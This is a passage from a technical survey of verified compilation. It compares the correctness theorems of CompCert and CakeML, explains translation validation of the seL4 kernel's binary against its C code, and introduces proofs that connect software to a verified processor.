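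A simulation of this kind shows that the compiled program can do what the source program does. Semantic preservation requires the converse, that the compiled program does nothing else. The converse follows if the compiled program is deterministic, because it then has only one behavior for given inputs, which must be the one that the simulation matched. C allows more than one evaluation order, so CompCert fixes one at the start.

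In *The verified CakeML compiler backend* (2019), Tan, Myreen and colleagues describe another way to handle endless loops. The semantics of most of the compiler's languages is an interpreter with a clock, a number that drops as the program makes function calls. The interpreter stops the program when the clock runs out. A program loops forever if it exhausts the clock for every starting value. The developers can then reason only about finite runs, and prove that the compiled program reaches a matching result if enough is added to its starting clock value.

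Because of this method, the compiler inserts dummy instructions when it inlines a function. Inlining replaces a function call with the function's body, so the compiled program would otherwise use less clock than the source. The dummy instructions use up the difference, and the compiler deletes them shortly before it produces machine code.

### CompCert's passes

CompCert's verified part has 15 passes and uses eight intermediate languages between C and assembly. Each pass has its own preservation proof, and the overall theorem follows from combining these proofs. Having many languages keeps each proof manageable because it deals with only one kind of change.

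| Language | What the translation into it does |
|---|---|
| Clight | Moves side effects out of expressions |
| C#minor | Makes operations explicit that depend on types, such as integer or floating-point addition |
| Cminor | Gives each function one block of stack memory for variables that need an address |
| CminorSel | Chooses operations that the processor offers |
| RTL | Turns each function into a graph of simple instructions with unlimited temporary variables |
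| LTL | Assigns the temporary variables to registers and stack slots |
| Linear | Arranges the graph's instructions in one sequence, with jumps |
| Mach | Fixes the layout of each function's stack memory |
| Asm (the final output) | Produces instructions for the target processor |

The remaining passes rewrite a program without changing its language. Most are optimizations on RTL, such as inlining, computing constants in advance, and removing repeated or useless calculations.

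### An untrusted register allocator and its checker

A function may have hundreds of temporary variables, but a processor has only a few dozen registers at most. The register allocator decides which variables can share a register and which have to go to memory. Good allocation needs elaborate heuristics, which would be laborious to prove correct. Checking a proposed allocation is much easier. Consider this short program:

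| Instruction | Variables still needed afterwards |
|---|---|
| *x* = read() | *x* |
| *y* = read() | *x*, *y* |
| *z* = *x* + *y* | *x*, *z* |
| *w* = *z* − *x* | *w* |
| print(*w*) | none |

Two variables that the program needs at the same time must be in different registers. So *x* cannot share a register with *y* or *z*, but *y* and *z* can share one. A checker only has to go through the rows and reject the allocation if two variables in the same row share a register. CakeML has a checker that works this way, and its developers proved that any allocation it accepts leaves the program's result unchanged.

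CompCert has checked its allocator's output since version 2.0 in 2013, according to its project news. The allocator is written in OCaml and has no proof. Checking its output is harder than in CakeML because the allocator also inserts instructions that move values between registers and memory, so the checker has to compare the whole function before and after allocation. If the checker rejects the result, compilation fails. The theorem covers only successful compilations, so it remains true however many bugs the allocator has. At worst, those bugs cause a compilation error or slow code.

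A full proof can take little work if the compiler writer chooses the algorithm well. Tan and colleagues split CakeML's normal register allocator into a heuristic that orders the variables and a procedure that gives each variable in turn a register that doesn't conflict with earlier choices. They proved the procedure correct for every possible order, so the heuristic needs no proof.

### What CompCert's theorem leaves out

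CompCert's theorem starts from a syntax tree, a structured representation of the program in which every expression has a type. It ends with a data structure that represents assembly code. The manual estimates that the proofs cover about 90% of the compiler's algorithms. Monniaux and Boulmé examined the rest and identified these unproved parts:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Preprocessor (an external program) | Includes files and expands macros |
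| Lexer and pre-parser | Split the text into words and tell type names from other names |
| Elaboration | Simplifies the parsed program and adds types |
| Model of assembly | Defines what each instruction does |
| Expansion and printing | Replaces compound instructions with real ones and writes them out as text |
| Assembler and linker (external programs) | Turn the text into an executable file |

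The main parser does have a proof, as does a type checker that runs after elaboration.

Monniaux and Boulmé describe an error in elaboration that gave an array the wrong size in programs like this one:

```
char data[] = {5,6,7};
int main() {
  char data[] = {5,6,7,8}, copy[sizeof(data)];
  return sizeof(copy);
}
```

There are two arrays called `data`. By the C standard, `sizeof(data)` refers to the inner one, whose declaration comes just before it, so `copy` should have size 4. CompCert used the outer `data` and gave `copy` size 3. A program that copied all four elements into `copy` would write past its end. The theorem was still true because it starts from the syntax tree, which already contained the wrong size, and the compiled code matched that tree.

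Monniaux and Boulmé found similar errors in the last steps of compilation. For some instructions that multiply and add in one step, CompCert printed the arguments in the wrong order. CompCert-KVX, a version for another processor, printed "nand" as "and". The assembler accepted the output in both cases because the incorrect instructions were still valid. On four processor families, a mistake in the code that expands memory copying made CompCert produce wrong programs without warning.

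Errors in the model of assembly are more insidious, because a proof can still check when it no longer guarantees correct code. The model lists which registers each compound instruction overwrites, and on three processor families the list was incomplete. No compiled program went wrong, because CompCert happened not to keep anything important in the registers missing from the list. But Monniaux and Boulmé describe a common optimization that would have relied on one of them. Someone could have added that optimization and proved it correct, and the compiler would still have produced wrong code.

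The theorem also assumes that CompCert compiles the whole program. In practice, people link its output with libraries built by other compilers, and CompCert does not formally specify the conventions that both compilers must follow. For example, if code from one compiler relies on the unused upper half of a register being zero and code from the other leaves arbitrary bits there, the combined program can fail.

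Monniaux and Boulmé report no bugs in CompCert's verified passes. Two of the bugs they report were in elaboration, and most were in the code that expands and prints assembly. Earlier random tests with the Csmith tool had given similar results. They also found no bugs caused by Rocq's extractor or by the axioms that connect Rocq to OCaml code. They conclude that academics pay too much attention to extraction, and that systematic tests of the printer and the assembly model would do more for reliability. Their findings support this for accidental bugs in CompCert but are weaker evidence about extraction in general. CompCert declares many OCaml functions as axioms but never assumes in an axiom how they behave, and other projects may be less cautious.

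Some of these gaps have since narrowed. Since version 3.10, the verified part of CompCert also handles bit fields, which pack several small numbers into one machine word. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, offers a tool called Valex that compares the finished executable with CompCert's assembly code for some processors. A separate research extension, CompCertELF, adds a verified assembler for x86.

### CakeML, from source text to bytes

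CakeML's theorem covers compilation from source text to the bytes of machine code, including the parser, type inference (which works out the type of every expression) and the assembler. The developers proved the parser and type inference sound and complete, so the compiler reports a syntax or type error only when the program has one.

Type inference also removes the condition on undefined behavior. In CakeML's semantics, the counterpart of undefined behavior is a run that ends in failure, and the developers proved that no well-typed program fails in this way. The compiler checks the types itself, so the programmer does not have to prove that the condition holds. A C compiler cannot do the same, because C's type system does not rule out errors such as reading past the end of an array.

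The compiler adds a runtime to each program, and the theorem covers much of it. The runtime includes a library for integers of any size and a garbage collector, which frees memory that the program no longer needs. Verifying the collector took some ingenuity because it depends on details elsewhere in the compiler. For example, it distinguishes references to data from small numbers and code addresses by the last bit, which is 1 for references and 0 for the others. On x86-64 an instruction can start at an odd address, so CakeML's assembler has to put code labels at even addresses, because the collector could otherwise mistake a code address for a reference to data.

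Register allocation also affects the garbage collector, which copies objects in the order in which it finds references to them on the stack. The allocator determines that order, so two equally correct allocations can place objects at different memory addresses, and a direct comparison of the two programs would fail. Tan and colleagues solved this by adding an arbitrary reordering of the stack entries to the semantics of one intermediate language. They proved the pass into that language correct for every reordering, so in the proof about register allocation they could choose one that makes the two programs agree. The reordering does not appear in the final theorem.

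The machine model allows for an operating system. Between any two instructions, other software may change memory that doesn't belong to the CakeML program.

### Running out of memory

CakeML's source semantics ignores the limits of real memory, so the theorem allows the compiled program to stop early:

> B(machine code) ⊆ B(S) ∪ {runs that follow some behavior in B(S) up to a point and then stop with an out-of-memory error}

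Suppose a program prints 1, 2, 3. The compiled version may print all three numbers or stop with an error before or after any of them, but it cannot print 1 and then 3.

A compiler whose output always ran out of memory immediately would satisfy this theorem. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that simple experiments show CakeML isn't such a compiler. The allowance for running out of memory still matters in practice, since three of their 16 benchmark programs did so with a heap of only 10 MB. A 2020 paper by Gómez-Londoño and others gives a way to prove how much memory is enough for a given program.

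CompCert instead assumes that memory is infinite and that `malloc`, the C function that requests memory, never fails. Careful C programmers check whether `malloc` failed, and Monniaux and Boulmé note that a verified optimization could in theory delete such a check as unnecessary, though they know of none in CompCert that does. CakeML's approach seems better because its theorem still holds on a machine with limited memory.

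### Compiling the compiler inside the logic

CompCert's executable comes from Rocq's unverified extractor and the OCaml compiler. CakeML's developers instead produce theirs by running the compiler on itself inside HOL4.

To run a function inside the logic means to prove what its result is. In the toy example, one can apply the definition of comp repeatedly to prove that comp(7 − (*x* − 2)) equals push 7, load *x*, push 2, sub, sub. This is far slower than running a program, but the result is a theorem. For CakeML, the process has three steps:

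1. A tool translates the compiler from HOL4 functions into a CakeML program *p*, and proves that *p* computes the same results as the functions.
2. HOL4 evaluates the compiler on *p*, which gives a theorem of the form compile(*p*) = *code*, where *code* is a specific list of bytes.
3. The developers apply the compiler's correctness theorem to *p*, which shows that *code* behaves as *p* does.

Together, these steps prove that the bytes implement the compiler, except that running them may exhaust memory. Generating the code requires neither an extractor nor an existing ML compiler, which is why the method comes up in discussions of compiler backdoors.

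In 2019 the translation took about nine hours and the evaluation another 24 to 30. Running the register allocator inside HOL4 was infeasible, so the developers ran it outside HOL4 as an ordinary program and had HOL4 check the result. The theorem needs no extra assumption because the checker is proved correct. The original version, which Kumar, Myreen and colleagues presented in *CakeML* (2014), could compile most of itself this way, but its last stage needed a separate manual proof.

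*Metamath Zero* (2019) criticizes the bootstrap as incomplete. CakeML compiles ML and HOL4 is written in ML, so ideally CakeML would compile the HOL4 that checks CakeML's proofs. But CakeML did not support enough of ML to compile HOL4. CakeML's build instructions specify running HOL4 on Poly/ML, an unverified compiler. A smaller verified prover, Candle, does run on CakeML, but according to *Metamath Zero* it couldn't handle many of the techniques in CakeML's proof.

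The criticism is correct but affects CakeML less than it may seem. CakeML's method prevents a bug in Poly/ML from directly damaging the compiler's executable, so such a bug would do harm only if it made HOL4 accept a false theorem about CakeML. A bug in the OCaml compiler could likewise make Rocq, which is an OCaml program, accept a false theorem about CompCert, but it could also miscompile CompCert itself.

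### How the two compilers compare

| | CompCert | CakeML |
|---|---|---|
| Source language | Almost all of C | A large subset of Standard ML |
| Main theorem starts from | Typed syntax tree | Source text |
| Main theorem ends with | Model of assembly code | Bytes of machine code |
| Condition on the program | No undefined behavior | None beyond the compiler's own checks |
| Memory | Infinite | May run out |
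| The compiler's own executable | From unverified extraction and compilation | From evaluation inside HOL4, with a proof |

CakeML's theorem covers more, but it also has assumptions. The models of the processors have to be accurate, and outside functions have to behave as the program's semantics specifies. A short piece of unverified assembly code has to set up memory and registers before the program starts. The compiler's user interface adds this code to its output, and no theorem covers the result because the developers have not formalized linking. So anyone using CakeML still has to trust an ordinary linker and the operating system's loader.

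The code CompCert generates runs about twice as fast as GCC's unoptimized code and, according to the manual, about 10% slower than GCC's code at the lowest regular optimization level. Developers commonly use higher levels for released software, so the gap in practice is probably larger, particularly for matrix calculations, because CompCert doesn't optimize loops.

Tan and colleagues compared CakeML with other ML compilers in 2019. When all the compilers used integers of unlimited size, CakeML was the fastest on two small programs that compute Fibonacci numbers. On programs that rely on very large integers, the MLton compiler was far faster. CakeML was also slower on programs that change arrays in place, partly because it never removed the run-time checks on array bounds. These benchmarks did not include CompCert, and a fair comparison would be difficult because the source languages differ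 so much.

For a new program in a functional language, CakeML leaves less to trust than CompCert does. CompCert is more useful for most existing embedded software, which is written in C and often can't tolerate pauses for garbage collection. Its guarantee is most useful when another tool has shown that the C code has no undefined behavior. That tool and CompCert must also agree on what C means, and doubts about this were among the seL4 team's reasons for not using CompCert.

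### Developments in 2025 and 2026

CompCert's recent releases have mostly made small improvements. Version 3.16 (September 2025) can produce code that works at any memory address, which modern operating systems expect, and optimizes 64-bit arithmetic better. Version 3.17 (February 2026) fixes minor bugs and represents Rocq's strings as ordinary OCaml strings.

In March 2026, CompCert passed qualification for a flight computer of the ATR 42 and 72, a family of regional airliners. Developers of critical avionics normally have to show by extra testing or by reviewing assembly code that the compiler has not introduced errors. According to the project's announcement, this was the first time that the use of a compiler earned credit towards certification under the relevant aviation standards, which include one on formal methods. The project also says that the qualification took a huge effort by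 AbsInt, with guidance from Airbus. Regulators evidently gave the proof some weight but did not accept it as sufficient on its own.

CakeML's developers have concentrated on supporting more source languages. The 2019 compiler had 12 intermediate languages and five target architectures, and CakeML's website now lists eight languages and six targets. A new source language needs a new proof only for the passes before it joins CakeML's existing ones. Pancake, a language for device drivers, joins near the end. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) reports that a Pancake program and its compiled machine code perform exactly the same input and output if there is enough stack space. Brack, a verified compiler for Scheme, followed in 2026.

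Dafny may be the most important addition. Its programmers write specifications next to their code, and an automatic prover checks that the two agree. In *Baking for Dafny*, Nezamabadi (2025) explains that Dafny's existing compiler translates a program into a language such as C# or Rust, which that language's own compiler then compiles, and that neither step has a proof. He had begun to write a replacement that goes through CakeML. In 2026 he, Myreen and Tan published a verified compiler for a subset of Dafny, along with a verified generator for the logical statements that Dafny's prover has to check. Proving both correct against the same semantics would rule out mismatches between how the verification tool and the compiler interpret the language.

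## Proof of one finished binary, the seL4 kernel

CompCert's and CakeML's theorems cover every program those compilers accept. For someone shipping a single program, it is enough to prove that this one executable does only what its source code allows. Amir Pnueli and others proposed this approach in 1998 and called it translation validation.

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and isolates programs from each other. seL4 is a microkernel, which provides only a few basic services, such as threads, memory protection and messages between programs, and leaves almost all device drivers to ordinary programs. In 2013 it had about 9,500 lines of C, and over 200,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL proof connected that code to its specification. The proof stopped at the C code, so anyone who ran seL4 still had to trust the gcc compiler.

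### Why the team did not use CompCert

The seL4 developers tried compiling the kernel with CompCert. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) explains why the result did not satisfy them. Each project had formalized the C standard in its own way, and the two formalizations might disagree. The risk is greatest where a kernel breaks the standard on purpose. For example, seL4 doesn't get its memory from `malloc`, because it allocates memory to other programs. If CompCert's semantics treats such code as undefined behavior, CompCert's theorem does not cover it.

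It would be hard to prove that the two semantics agree, because CompCert's is in Rocq and seL4's is in Isabelle/HOL, and their logics are not directly compatible. The seL4 semantics also translates most of each C program straight into Isabelle functions, so it has no general representation of C programs about which to prove a single theorem. Someone would have to prove agreement separately for each program, and comparing the program directly with its machine code is no harder in principle.

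*seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021), a post on the blog microkerneldude, adds the practical reasons that CompCert optimizes systems code much less well than gcc and that industry prefers gcc. The post also cites bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, but a reader replied that the evidence dated from 2011 and that the front end had since gained proofs, though elaboration still lacks one. The mismatch between the two semantics remains.

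Translation validation avoids the mismatch because the proof about the binary starts from exactly the C semantics at which the older proof ended. Sewell (2017) points out in *Translation Validation for Verified, Efficient and Timely Operating Systems* that even experts disagree about what the C standard means. With this method, gcc and the tool that reads C into Isabelle could both depart from the standard, and the proof would still hold if their interpretations of seL4's code matched closely enough.

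### Two programs in one language

C source and ARM machine code look very different, so the method first translates both into a simple common language. Each function becomes a graph, where each node assigns a value to a variable, chooses between two paths, or calls another function. A run ends at one of two special nodes, Ret for a normal return or Err for an error.

On the C side, loops and `break` statements become arrows between nodes. Pointers become 32-bit numbers, and the whole memory becomes one large variable. Wherever the C standard forbids something, such as following a null pointer or overflowing a signed integer, the graph has a branch to Err. The older seL4 proof had shown that the kernel never does these things, so the new proof can assume that the C side never reaches Err. This satisfies the condition on undefined behavior that CompCert users have to establish separately. Sewell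 and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that the graphs refine the C semantics.

The binary side starts from a formal model of the ARM instruction set, written in HOL4 at Cambridge and tested against real chips. Reasoning directly with such a detailed model is hopelessly tedious, so Magnus Myreen had built a decompiler that extracts the relevant part for a given piece of machine code. Sewell and colleagues illustrate it with a C function that returns (*i* + *j*) / 2 for two unsigned numbers. gcc compiles this into three instructions: add register 1 to register 0, shift register 0 right by one bit, and return. From the three instructions the decompiler produces this function:

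> avg(*r*₀, *r*₁) = (*r*₁ + *r*₀) shifted right by one bit

The decompiler also produces a HOL4 theorem that, if the processor starts these instructions with *r*₀ and *r*₁ in the two registers, it will reach the return address with avg(*r*₀, *r*₁) in register 0. A bug in the decompiler would therefore normally make the proof fail rather than produce a wrong description.

The addition wraps around at 2³². If both inputs are 2³¹, the sum becomes 0 and so does the "average". The C function has the same defect, so the machine code is a faithful translation. Whether the C function should behave that way must be settled in the proof above.

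Local variables were harder to handle because gcc keeps some of them on the stack, a region of ordinary memory, while seL4's C semantics keeps them separate from memory. Sewell and colleagues changed the decompiler to identify which instructions use the stack and to treat the stack as a separate list of values. This is feasible because the C subset used for seL4 forbids taking the address of a local variable.

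### Asking a solver for a counterexample

The tool pairs each function in the binary with its C counterpart and tries to prove that, if the two start with matching inputs and the same memory, they finish with matching outputs and the same memory. Whether inputs and outputs match depends on ARM's calling convention, the rules for which register or stack slot holds which argument. The machine code must also avoid Err and return with certain registers holding their original values.

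An SMT solver does most of the work. This is a program that takes a logical formula, here about 32-bit numbers and memory, and searches for values that make it true. The tool gives it a formula describing a counterexample: the inputs match, but the outputs don't. For the averaging function, the solver would look for numbers with

> *i* = *r*₀, *j* = *r*₁, and (*i* + *j*) / 2 ≠ avg(*r*₀, *r*₁)

If the solver reports that no such numbers exist, the functions agree on all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs. When a function calls another function that has its own pair, the tool assumes that the two called functions give matching results for matching inputs, and proves this separately.

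Loops need more, because a formula can only describe finitely many paths. If a loop runs exactly four times, the solver can confirm that a fifth repetition is impossible, and the tool then writes out the four repetitions in full. A loop with no such fixed limit needs induction. Take this invented function:

```
unsigned f(unsigned n) {
  unsigned i = 0, s = 0;
  while (i != n) { s = s + 5*i; i = i + 1; }
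  return s;
}
```

A compiler could avoid the multiplication by keeping a running multiple of 5, and it could count down from *n* instead of up to it. Suppose it does both, using registers *a*, *b* and *c*:

| | C function | Machine code |
|---|---|---|
| Start | *i* = 0, *s* = 0 | *a* = 0, *b* = 0, *c* = *n* |
| Test | Leave the loop if *i* = *n* | Leave the loop if *c* = 0 |
| Body | Add 5*i* to *s*, then 1 to *i* | Add *b* to *a*, then 5 to *b*, and subtract 1 from *c* |
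| Result | *s* | *a* |

For *n* = 3, the variables have these values each time the two programs reach their tests:

| Visit | *i* | *s* | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

In every row, *a* = *s*, *b* = 5*i* and *c* = *n* − *i*. The two tests are a pair of split points, which are corresponding places in the two programs. The proof has to show that whenever the machine code reaches its test for the *k*th time, the C function also reaches its test for the *k*th time, and that the three equations hold then.

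At the first visit they hold because 0 = 0, 0 = 5 × 0 and *n* = *n* − 0. Now suppose they hold at some visit and the machine code goes round again. Then *c* is not 0, so *i* is not *n*, and the C function goes round again too. The new values still match:

> *a* + *b* = *s* + 5*i*
> *b* + 5 = 5(*i* + 1)
> *c* − 1 = *n* − (*i* + 1)

The solver can check each of these steps for all 32-bit values, including those that wrap around. When the machine code leaves the loop, *c* = 0, so *i* = *n* and the C function leaves its loop too, with *s* equal to *a*. If a machine-code loop runs forever, the induction shows that the C loop does too, which refinement allows.

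The actual rule also allows a proof to assume the relation at several successive visits when proving it for the next one. The proof can skip the first few visits on either side, since compilers sometimes move the first repetitions out of a loop.

A search program finds the split points and the equations, mostly by trying the possibilities. For 33 of the 43 loops in seL4, the first candidate that passed a quick check on the early visits was right. The other ten loops took 15 attempts on average, and the worst took 84. The checking phase rejects wrong guesses, so they do no harm to the proof.

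### What the tool could prove at each optimization level

gcc has several optimization levels. Level 2, written -O2, is the usual choice for fast code, while -O1 applies fewer transformations. Sewell and colleagues ran their tool on both:

| | gcc -O1 | gcc -O2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the binary | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Function pairs | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Failed | 0 | 18 |
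| Left aside | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the comparison | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

Decompilation with proofs took another six to eight hours. At -O1 the proof covers every function that the proof about the C code covered, and most of the start-up functions, which the C proof left out. Of the 26 functions not covered, 21 operate the hardware directly, and the C proof also relied on assumptions about these. Three are start-up functions with nested loops, which the tool couldn't handle. The last two belong to an optional fast path for common system calls, and gcc had inlined hardware operations into them.

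More functions were left aside at -O2, also mainly because of inlining, which affected 47 functions. gcc also changed how some functions receive their arguments, for instance by dropping unused ones. These functions no longer followed the calling convention, so the tool could not pair them with C functions and had to merge them into their callers.

Excluding the functions set aside, the tool proved 145 of 163 pairs at -O2, or 89%. Most of the 18 failures were loops for which it found no split points. For example, a compiler may take a loop that writes to the same memory location on every repetition and replace those writes with a single write after the loop. The final result is the same, but the two memories differ during the loop, so the states never match there. In such cases the tool finds no proof, but the translation may well be correct.

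Choosing -O1 instead of -O2 makes seL4's system calls 15–20% slower. Sewell's later thesis used a better search to address the more complex loop optimizations. But *Proving compilation correctness*, a project summary by Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, still claims proofs for all the covered functions only at -O1, and for many of them at -O2.

### Mismatches between gcc and the C model

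Sewell and colleagues found no compiler faults, though they did find several places where gcc's assumptions differed from those in seL4's C semantics. The absence of faults is weaker evidence for gcc than it may seem, because the seL4 team had already run into compiler defects and avoided the known ones by rearranging code, choosing suitable versions of gcc and switching off certain options.

One discrepancy was the size of enumeration types, which C programmers use for short lists of named constants. The C standard lets the compiler choose how many bytes they occupy. The tool that reads C into Isabelle assumed four, but gcc on ARM uses the smallest size that fits the values. The team removed the discrepancy by replacing seL4's enumeration types with 32-bit integers.

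A subtler problem concerned the strict-aliasing rule, which lets C compilers assume that a program never uses one memory address for two incompatible types, such as an integer and a floating-point number. Many optimizations depend on this assumption. The seL4 proof had shown that pointers were non-null and aligned but had not specifically covered the rule. Sewell and colleagues added the missing checks to the C model, and the old proof needed almost no changes.

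The kernel still breaks the rule in two cases. It has to when it reuses memory for a new kind of object, which is harmless because no system call both reads an object and converts it. It also breaks the rule in a function that fills memory one word at a time, where gcc could in principle have produced unwanted code. The proof about the binary is evidence that it did not, at least in the build that the team checked. Checking the output thus covered code that a compiler theorem would probably have excluded as undefined behavior.

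The old proof also could not adequately show that the kernel never overwrites its own machine code, constants or stack. Sewell and colleagues added checks for this, but they still had to assume that these regions are in the right places when the kernel starts. Sewell's thesis lists further minor defects in the seL4 verification and their repairs.

### How far to trust the comparison

The result consists of three proofs in three tools, and no single theorem covers the whole route from C to machine code. Isabelle/HOL covers the step from C to graphs, HOL4 covers the decompilation, and a custom tool with two SMT solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, covers the comparison. Sewell notes that the proofs could be combined in Isabelle by stating the results of the other two tools as hypotheses and deriving the correctness of the machine code from them.

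The comparison is the weakest of the three. Isabelle and HOL4 each have a small kernel that checks every step, but the custom tool accepts a solver's report that no counterexample exists. In the 2013 runs it ran Z3 first, then SONOLAR if Z3 gave no answer within two seconds, so a wrong result from either could have let a bad translation through. The checking phase also shared some code with the search and relied on the search to have inlined functions correctly. In 2013 the conversion of the decompiler's output to graphs was also unproved, but the version in the thesis produces the graphs directly, with a proof.

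Sewell later reproduced parts of the comparison's reasoning inside Isabelle/HOL. He confirmed that the basic principles are sound, though the theory was more complicated than expected and is connected to variants of the axiom of choice. A full replay of the proofs in Isabelle, which would remove the solvers from the trusted computing base, was still incomplete.

This weaker assurance matters little for accidental compiler bugs. A bug in gcc would go unnoticed only if a solver bug hid exactly that error, which is unlikely because the two programs are unrelated. Someone who deliberately tampers with the compiler could look for a solver bug that hides the change, so the solvers are a more realistic target for an attacker.

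### Which versions of seL4 have a binary proof

seL4 runs on many processors, and its proofs differ from one version to the next. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists "binary correctness" for just one configuration, a 32-bit ARMv7 kernel for the Sabre Lite board. Even the other ARMv7 configurations lack it. The 64-bit ARM version has proofs about its C code, including security proofs that seL4 announced as complete in 2026, but anyone who uses it still has to trust the compiler and linker. The same is true of the version for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors.

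This is easy to miss in the project's overview, seL4's *Supported platforms*. There, "Verified" means that all proofs for a platform are complete, and the overview mentions functional correctness, integrity and information flow, but not the binary.

The status of RISC-V, an open instruction set, is less clear. The seL4 team announced a binary proof for the 64-bit RISC-V kernel in May 2021, but the current list of configurations does not include binary correctness for RISC-V. The toolchain has the same design as the ARM one, but it uses a RISC-V model developed at SRI, a research institute, instead of the Cambridge model. Moving from 32 to 64 bits was the main difficulty, because the number of states that a solver may have to consider grows exponentially with the word size. Matthew Brecknell, Zoltan Kocsis and others got the solvers to handle the 64-bit kernel.

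The likely explanation is that the tool has fallen behind. In *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (September 2025), Spinale wrote that restoring it to its "former glory" would require catching up with changes in both seL4 and gcc. He was also rewriting the tool with funding from the seL4 Foundation. The new checking phase was complete, but the search was not, and support for 64-bit ARM and -O2 was a later goal. The verification part of seL4's *Development Roadmap* has no entry for binary proofs on any architecture.

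Some of the work has resumed, now to establish how long the kernel can take in the worst case. Real-time systems need a guaranteed upper limit on this time, which depends on how often each loop in the binary can run. Sewell had used his toolchain to carry such loop limits over from the C code to the machine code. *Resurrecting seL4’s WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) reports that the toolchain now runs on the RISC-V kernel, though work on the loop limits is still under way. The old timing results no longer apply, because the kernel has changed too much and ARM stopped publishing instruction timings for a while.

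### What the seL4 proofs still assume

Even where the binary proof exists, it covers only the translation of the verified C code. The hand-written assembly, the boot code and the hardware remain outside. The complete list in *What the Proofs Assume* contains several further items:

| Assumption | Why the claim depends on it |
|---|---|
| The assembly code manages caches and address translation correctly | The proof treats memory as if neither had any effect on the kernel's behavior |
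| Devices with direct memory access are absent or behave well | Such a device can write to memory without going through the processor, and so could overwrite the kernel |
| The team has identified all the conditions under which virtual memory is harmless to the kernel | Isabelle checks that the kernel meets the listed conditions, but not that the list is complete |
| Secrets leak only through channels in the model | The model has no timing, so the confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through it |

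An ordinary device driver can't break seL4's security, because the kernel confines it like any other program. But a driver for a device with direct memory access could make the device overwrite the kernel, so seL4 requires a separate proof about that driver. Such devices are common, since network cards and disk controllers use direct memory access for speed.

Timing leaks arise because a processor keeps recently used data in small, fast memories. If the kernel switches from one program to another without clearing these memories, the first program's memory accesses affect how fast the second one runs, and the second can measure the difference. Sison (2026) explains that the traditional interface between hardware and software does not specify speed. A proof that starts from the instruction set therefore has no information about timing.

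These assumptions have failed in practice. The seL4 project reports no functional defects in verified code since 2009, but small ones in every class of unverified code. In 2026 the developers audited the code in verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. They fixed problems for release 17.0.0, several of which the AI company Anthropic had reported.

### Checking the output or proving the compiler

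One advantage of checking a binary over verifying a compiler is that the proof does not depend on how the binary was produced. gcc's developers can add optimizations without proving them correct. If a compiler bug or backdoor alters the translation of a checked function, the comparison should fail. The check also covers the linker, which CompCert's theorem leaves out.

The disadvantage is that the proof covers only one binary. A new version of seL4, a different compiler option or an update to gcc produces a different binary, and somebody has to run the tools again. According to the project's list of known caveats, users must trust the compiler and linker unless they are "additionally running" the binary toolchain. Each run takes several hours of computing, which is acceptable for an occasional release but would be a nuisance for every small change.

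Rerunning the tools may also not be enough. The part of the decompiler that recognizes stack accesses relies on patterns in gcc's output, and Sewell and colleagues had to adjust it each time they changed gcc versions. If the comparison fails on a correct binary, the developers have to improve the tool, rewrite the C code or choose a lower optimization level. They rewrote two functions in seL4 for this reason, one of them because it had so many possible paths that the solvers never finished. CompCert's developers do the corresponding work once for all users.

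The method also doesn't deliver all of gcc's speed, because the complete proof requires -O1. CompCert's code is usually somewhat slower than gcc's at -O1, so seL4 still gained speed by using gcc, but less than a comparison with gcc's best code would suggest.

The method also fits seL4 unusually well because the kernel is small, has few loops, and already had a large proof tied to one particular C semantics. Sewell and colleagues hoped to try their tool on other open-source projects, but the program that reads C into Isabelle tended to reject them, often for harmless features such as repeated type definitions. CompCert is probably the better choice for a C program without such an existing proof, if its speed is acceptable, because its own proof requires no further work for each new build. Checking the binary is easier to justify when a program's proof already depends on a different C semantics,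 provided that someone will fund the tool's maintenance. The tool has not kept up with seL4, and most of the kernel's verified configurations still rely on an unverified compiler.

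## Proofs that include the processor

The binary proof of seL4 ends at a formal model of the ARM instruction set, and CakeML's theorem ends at a similar model when the target is a commercial processor. Both therefore assume that the chip behaves as described in the model. Anyone who has the processor's design can replace part of this assumption with a proof that the circuit implements the model. A few research projects have done this and connected the result to proofs about software.

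### What it means for a processor to be correct

Engineers describe digital circuits in a hardware description language, such as Verilog. A description lists the circuit's registers and specifies how their contents change at each clock tick. A semantics for the language gives the description a mathematical meaning, so a proof can compare the circuit with the instruction set model.

The comparison is a simulation, as in a compiler proof, except that the two sides measure time differently. The model takes one step per instruction and the circuit takes one per clock cycle. Suppose an invented processor executes two instructions, which put 7 in register 1 and then add 1 to it:

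| Instructions completed in the model | Clock cycles in the circuit | Program counter | Register 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

The program counter holds the address of the next instruction. In cycles 1, 2 and 4 to 6, the circuit is waiting for memory, and the model has no corresponding states. The correctness theorem assumes that the two sides start in matching states. It then promises that for every number *k* there is a number *m* such that

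> the circuit after *m* clock cycles matches the model after *k* instructions

Two states match if they agree on memory and on every register that a programmer can see.

Including the processor in the proof turns a theorem about machine code into one about the circuit. If a program has the right answer in memory after *k* instructions, the circuit has the same answer in memory after the corresponding *m* cycles.

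Pipelining makes the proof harder because a pipelined processor starts new instructions before it has finished earlier ones. The circuit's state can mix the effects of several instructions, so the proof has to keep track of the unfinished ones. The specification can still be simple. In a 2026 verification lab for students at MIT, it may execute one instruction per cycle, because it defines what an instruction does and not how long it takes.

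For the same reason, a theorem of this kind doesn't rule out timing leaks through the cache. A processor can cause these leaks even through instructions it executes speculatively, before it knows whether the program needs them, as *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution* (2025) explains.

### CakeML on the Silver processor

Silver is a small 32-bit processor with an instruction set designed to support CakeML. It executes instructions in order, without a pipeline. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) proved the processor correct in HOL4 and joined the proof to CakeML's compiler theorem. They also ran Silver on an FPGA, a chip whose circuitry the user can configure.

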